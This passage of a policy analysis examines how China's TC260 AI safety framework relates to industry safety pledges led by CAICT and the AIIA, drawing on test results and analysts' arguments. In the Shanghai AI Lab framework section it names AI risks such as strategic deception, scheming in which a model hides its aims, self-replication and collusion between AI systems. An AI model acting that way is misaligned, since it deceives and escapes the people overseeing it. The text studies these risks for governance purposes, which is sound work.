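Concordia AI saw CAICT's request for reports by March 2025 as a sign that CAICT was serious about carrying out the 2024 pledges, but noted that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks. In its request, CAICT cited OpenAI and Anthropic policies that contain such thresholds, but it didn't require the signatories to adopt any.

The results appeared in July 2025 on a website that CAICT and the AIIA had set up. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the site briefly summarizes 43 common practices for carrying out the six pledges. Concordia AI found the summaries relatively generic and without detail on what individual companies do, so a reader can't use them to check whether DeepSeek, for example, tests whether its models can help with weapons.

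The website also lists five new signatories for 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. Concordia AI describes them as joining the original 17, which suggests that CAICT added them to its existing list, with DeepSeek still on it, rather than starting a new round of signing. None of the five is known mainly for developing frontier models.

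At the session where CnAISDA released the companies' revised 2025 pledges, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The pledges are less specific, mentioning only "high-risk scenarios".

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments led by the AIIA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions them in its account of OpenClaw, an AI agent whose rapid spread in China led several government bodies to issue warnings. The names of the companies and the wording of the commitments are unverified, so it is unclear whether they contain any threshold. They still show that agents remained on the AIIA's agenda after the 2025 revision removed them from the sixth pledge.

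TC260 responded to OpenClaw by drafting a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing it safely. The AIIA instead focused on the cloud companies that host such agents, collecting their best practices and running security tests.

### The Shanghai AI Lab framework

China does have a detailed document of the kind that Seoul signatories promised, but a company did not write it. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory, and Concordia AI, which advises on AI safety and publishes much of the English-language reporting on it in China, released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. They cover seven areas:

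- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model hides its aims
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk developers should not tolerate. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it needs stronger safeguards and should control who uses the model. Past the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. In the network attack example, the developer would know what to do once it had established which line the model had crossed.

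The lines come from the idea that safety should advance in proportion to capability, which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented in 2024 as the "45-degree law". An accompanying technical report evaluated 18 leading models. Some crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one.

The two organisations offer the framework as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. Its publication by Shanghai AI Lab does not commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to follow it, and the laboratory cannot halt another organisation's release. State backing gives the document prestige but no legal force. A company would have its own frontier safety framework only if it adopted the thresholds, named the people who apply them and accepted the condition for stopping.

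The document could still influence companies through technical standards. In March 2026, TC260, the committee behind the framework, set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou, who wrote the red lines, and one of its vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT, the think tank behind the pledges. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The group's published priorities for 2026 include agent safety and the grading of AI applications but do not mention red lines for models.

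Support for thresholds has spread further since then. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with "capability thresholds set in advance", where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include staff of CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. But the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any institution, so taking part did not commit these companies to thresholds.

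### What tests of Chinese models have found

Chinese companies rarely publish safety test results, though a developer can do so without having a framework. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

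Seven of the nine developers had signed the 2024 pledges, with ByteDance signing through a subsidiary. The overall percentage shows that outsiders have little information for checking the pledge to test. It doesn't show that the companies broke that pledge, since they may have tested in private. It also doesn't show whether they became more open after signing, because the count begins three years before the pledges.

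CAICT runs its own tests. In July 2025 it graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low and nine as medium. CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the models, which protects the companies that take part but means users can't use the results to choose a safer product.

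In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark. These risks are much closer to what a frontier safety framework covers than the pledges are. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the additions. In the first results, agents that run on users' devices had low rates of harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks.

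Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares Chinese and foreign models. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes its first edition, which tracked models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. That edition calculated risk indices for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and reported that risk had risen sharply in all four over the previous year.

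The 2026 editions give a more mixed picture. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in July and announced in August that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The announcement's headline does not identify those models, so it doesn't show whether any were Chinese. The size of the increase for Chinese developers alone is also unverified.

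## What analysts say about the links, and how well the arguments hold

People who call the TC260 framework and the companies' pledges "linked" could mean different things. Both may come from the same source, such as a government policy that TC260 and the AIIA were following. One may have borrowed from the other, with the AIIA's drafters working from TC260's text. Or one may help put the other into effect, as when a regulator turns a pledge into a rule or uses the framework to judge a company's conduct.

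These claims need different evidence. Shared themes are enough to suggest a common source. Showing borrowing requires wording or structure that the drafters are unlikely to have found elsewhere. Showing a channel requires evidence that somebody acted on the document, and the wording hardly matters.

Analysts have mostly written about the framework and the pledges separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both in its chapter on risk management but draws no link between them. It mentions the pledges next to the Seoul commitments and, some pages later, lists version 2.0 of the framework among voluntary guidance from governments and regional bodies. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also pair the pledges with the Seoul commitments, in a footnote to a sentence about joint commitments on "capability thresholds" and other matters. This overstates the pledges, which contain no thresholds.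 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) classes the pledges as self-governance that goes beyond government regulation.

Surveys like these cover each document in a few sentences, so the lack of any mention of a link is weak evidence that none exists. But it means the case for a link has to rely on arguments analysts made about other subjects.

### Did the pledges come from Seoul?

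Singer (2025), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the 2024 pledges. The paper was published a month after the companies signed.

The case for a link between the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones rests mainly on comparing the two texts. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and can't do, set up internal structures for security, and use frontier models on global problems. Both also call for more basic research on the risks of large models. Singer finds that some of the language is identical. The timing is also consistent with a link, since the Seoul summit took place seven months earlier and its organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand.

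Singer also sees a familiar pattern in which China launches a domestic project in "Party-speak" before converging with an international one. For example, the Chinese government announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the UK-led Bletchley Declaration in November 2023.

The comparison makes some influence from the Seoul commitments likely. Concordia AI independently noticed similarities in the requirements for transparency and safety research. AI Frontiers also reported that the pledges "closely mirror" the Seoul commitments, but Singer co-wrote that article, so it adds little support.

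The identical wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies signed a Chinese text and anyone translating it into English would naturally use the established English terms. CAICT could also have learned directly from developers' policies on red-teaming and dangerous capabilities, which had been appearing since 2023. It cited two of them when it followed up with the signatories. In the preface to its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance from the same month as the pledges, CAICT writes that it drew widely on international action, other economies' efforts and industry practice. This supports the idea of some foreign source more than it supports Seoul specifically.

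The Bletchley example doesn't fit very well either, because the Chinese initiative came before that summit, whereas the pledges came after Seoul. Singer hoped more Chinese firms would join the Seoul commitments around the time of the Paris summit, but only two did.

### What Seoul leaves unexplained

Singer concedes that the texts differ in substance. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, which the Chinese pledges lack. The Chinese pledges have more on securing data and infrastructure, and a line on open source. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but Singer cites no statement from a drafter to support it.

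A TC260 origin is most plausible for the additions, because data and infrastructure security are central to a cybersecurity committee's work and version 1.0 of the framework had appeared three months before the pledges. A drafter could also have taken the general form from Seoul and the security clauses from TC260, so evidence of Seoul's influence isn't evidence against TC260's. Singer's article doesn't test this possibility because it never mentions TC260.

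However, CAICT didn't need TC260 for this material, since it had published its own AI security framework in 2022. To show that CAICT borrowed from TC260, an analyst would have to find something in the pledges that also appears in version 1.0 but not in the Seoul commitments, CAICT's earlier work or general government policy. Nobody has published such a comparison.

A shared political source is much easier to establish. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. CAICT opens its December 2024 report with the same initiative and quotes its call to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. But the initiative is too general to explain much beyond the slogans, since it includes no instruction to set up a safety team or run penetration tests.

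TC260 could also have borrowed from the pledges, which named agents and embodied AI almost two years before TC260 gave them their own risk groups. Here too there is a simpler explanation. In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV that appears in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng attributes the change to models moving, since late 2025, from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

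TC260 also had closer material to draw on than the pledge, which has only a phrase about agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the committee had published a 90-page report on agents that spring, which identified 11 threats across perception, planning, memory and action. Planning and memory reappear as headings in version 3.0.

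### From pledge to binding rule

Singer also argues that the 2024 pledges could be an early draft of future regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an industry "self-discipline" pledge. According to Singer, these recommendations became the basis for China's rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in their feeds.

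The argument holds only if regulators used the AIIA's work, rather than merely acting after it, and a similar route is open today. Singer asserts that regulators used the work but doesn't show which provisions came from the AIIA. Two successes are also weak evidence of the odds unless we know how many AIIA documents led to nothing.

The division between ministries need not stop ideas from passing between them. The CAC led the work on both of the earlier rules, so if Singer is right, it has already taken up ideas from an MIIT-linked body. The two ministries also still issue policy together. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on agent safety, reports that the CAC, MIIT and China's planning agency jointly released policy opinions on agents in 2026. According to the paper, the agencies rely on companies' self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation for lower-risk fields such as entertainment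 and office work. An AIIA pledge would fit easily into that approach. The AIIA had published separate commitments on agents that February, which matches the sequence Singer describes, although nothing shows that the agencies used them.

The bigger problem with the precedent is that it involves subjects the CAC already had strong reasons to regulate. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 interview, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie describes recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI as successive targets of a campaign to control information between 2021 and 2023. The AIIA may have supplied useful detail for rules that were coming anyway. Safety teams and red-teaming don't have the same political push behind them, so the precedent is a poor guide to how quickly they would become compulsory.

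MIIT can also make rules without waiting for the CAC to take the lead. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued final measures on ethics reviews of AI. Concordia AI explains that universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit". CAICT then announced plans for standards to support the measures, covering the committees and their procedures.

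The ethics committee required by the measures resembles the safety team that companies pledged to set up, and CAICT was involved in both. But a committee that approves projects differs from a team that tests models, and nothing shows that the measures grew out of the pledges. The measures do show that the ministry behind CAICT can turn a promise about a company's internal organisation into a duty.

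### The framework as a yardstick

In the CCTV interview, Wen is asked why companies would follow a document that isn't law. Wen replies that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick (*biaochi*, 标尺) to measure companies against when supervising them. 杭州网 also reports Wen's second reason, that companies which follow the framework voluntarily will earn more trust from consumers and users.

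The reasoning about regulators makes sense. An official deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions needs a standard to compare it against, and a document written under the CAC's guidance is an obvious choice. A company that expects officials to use the framework this way has a reason to comply in advance. However, Wen gives no example of a regulator doing so, and was speaking on state television two days after the release. An inspection report or penalty decision that cites the framework would be much better evidence.

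The framework is also rather flexible. In the full interview, which 华侨网 republished in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen describes a "dynamic balance" in which requirements rise and fall with the level of risk. That leaves officials plenty of room to decide what a particular company should have done.

If regulators do use the framework this way, a company could point to the safety team and red-teaming records it promised under the pledges as proof that it met TC260's recommendations. The pledges would then help put the framework into practice, even if their drafters had never read it. TC260 allows for this in version 3.0, which gives industry self-discipline a role in governance.

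Tang Ning suggests in CNR's report that industry bodies help to write standards, which could give the AIIA another way to develop its pledges. Like other industry bodies, it could start with group standards, which an association issues for itself. It could turn its pledges into these, and some could later become industry or national standards.

### The standards route

Technical standards are the best-documented way for the framework to take effect. SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow the framework's basic elements and future AI legislation to refer to it. Sheehan and Singer similarly conclude that version 2.0 is mainly a roadmap for Chinese officials and developers. Although the official English translation suggests a foreign audience, TC260 released the text during the domestic Cybersecurity Week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to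 work on standards.

According to Concordia AI, the 24 standards in TC260's draft plan of January 2025 include approved and unfinished standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and planned standards on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment and agents. One proposal was for a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was working on it.

The results so far lean towards familiar problems. Sheehan and Singer report that standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. Labelling was already a priority for the CAC, which issued binding measures on it in March 2025, so these standards would probably have appeared without the framework.

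In September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines cover three kinds of incident: harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. Companies grade each incident on four levels, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. They must also prepare response teams, monitor their systems and report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks but not loss of control.

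Concordia AI notes that the guidelines closely follow China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents. They also don't use the framework's five-level scale, perhaps because they grade incidents that have happened, while the framework grades risks that might occur. So at least some of what TC260 issues after the framework comes from older cybersecurity practice.

Work on agents is a better example of the framework and the standards developing together. In its spring 2026 report, TC260 proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years, on subjects such as testing agents and securing systems of cooperating agents. Concordia AI reads this as a shift from one-off warnings to more systematic governance. Version 3.0 of the framework, published a few months later, has an appendix on managing agent risks, but the eight standards are still proposals.

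MIIT's standards committee was planning similar work. Its March 2025 draft guide covers areas including governance capabilities, infrastructure, data, models and applications. According to Concordia AI, the topics of the planned standards include interpretability, risk classification and agent safety. MIIT and TC260 therefore each planned their own standards on agents and risk classification.

MIIT's committee is the more natural channel for turning the pledges into standards. It belongs to the same ministry as CAICT, and its headings on data and infrastructure correspond to two of the six pledges. Any standard on how companies should carry out those pledges could well come from that committee, independently of TC260. But a CAICT official is a vice-chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety, which gives CAICT a direct say in TC260's standards. This is a firmer link than any similarity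 of wording, but it dates from 2026, so it can't explain how the 2024 pledges were written.

### The sceptics' case

All these channels matter less if Chinese companies and regulators don't take the most severe risks seriously. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that they don't. It was written for the Asia Society, a US organisation, after several of the contributors attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not as a research priority of its own. Graylin also reports that regulators care mainly about information security and politically sensitive content, and that loss of control is "largely absent from lab priorities".

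Graylin relies on conversations with unnamed people who had interests of their own. Several argued that American chip restrictions make laboratories cut corners on safety, an argument that Chinese developers have an interest in making to an American visitor. The conversations took place two months before version 3.0. Still, Graylin's account agrees with Sheehan's. In the ChinaTalk interview, Sheehan says Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks is "nowhere near" the American level, and explains that they already have so many regulatory obligations that they don't add voluntary tests.

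If this is right, it weakens the case for the pledges but strengthens Wen's argument, because a company that treats safety as compliance will pay more attention to a standard that a regulator can apply than to a promise nobody enforces. Zhipu's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is a counterexample, since neither the pledges nor any known rule required it, but it is only one case.

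CAICT's priorities also count against the view that the framework and the pledges are one programme. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report that ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT gave loss of control and AI self-awareness a "medium-low priority". It rated their severity as very high, but considered the danger unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The report does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed them in public.

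Two months earlier, TC260 had made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because TC260 was listing principles and CAICT was deciding what to do first. An organization can believe a disaster must never happen and still spend this year's money on data leaks. CAICT also added loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Still, the ranking suggests that CAICT sets its own priorities rather than taking them from TC260.

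Concordia AI, which isn't wholly detached because it has joined TC260's working group, called the 2024 pledges the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about large-scale risks in version 2.0 of the framework, but say China still gives more weight to development than to risk. In the Asia Society report, Paul Triolo disagrees with much of Graylin's emphasis and describes a maturing network of institutions with different specialities, naming CAICT and TC260 together as standards bodies within it. None of these analysts comes closer to linking the framework with the commitments, but Triolo is describing the institutions, not their documents, and taking part in the same conference doesn't show that the institutions coordinate their work.

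Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge the level of concern or its direction. In ChinaTalk, Sheehan recalls asking people involved in version 2.0 what its new language on safety meant. They said the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. That fits with the subject's growing prominence in TC260's texts, its low ranking in CAICT's report and the limited voluntary testing by companies. Sheehan also thinks Chinese regulators tend to control information first and address other social effects later, so their focus on content may not last.

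Growing concern on both sides would not show that the framework and the pledges influence each other, because TC260, CAICT and the companies have all watched the same models become more capable. In the same interview, Sheehan says that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, was a "bomb" that disrupted the discussion in 2026, and that some Chinese officials were apparently shaken while others treated it as one more cybersecurity problem.
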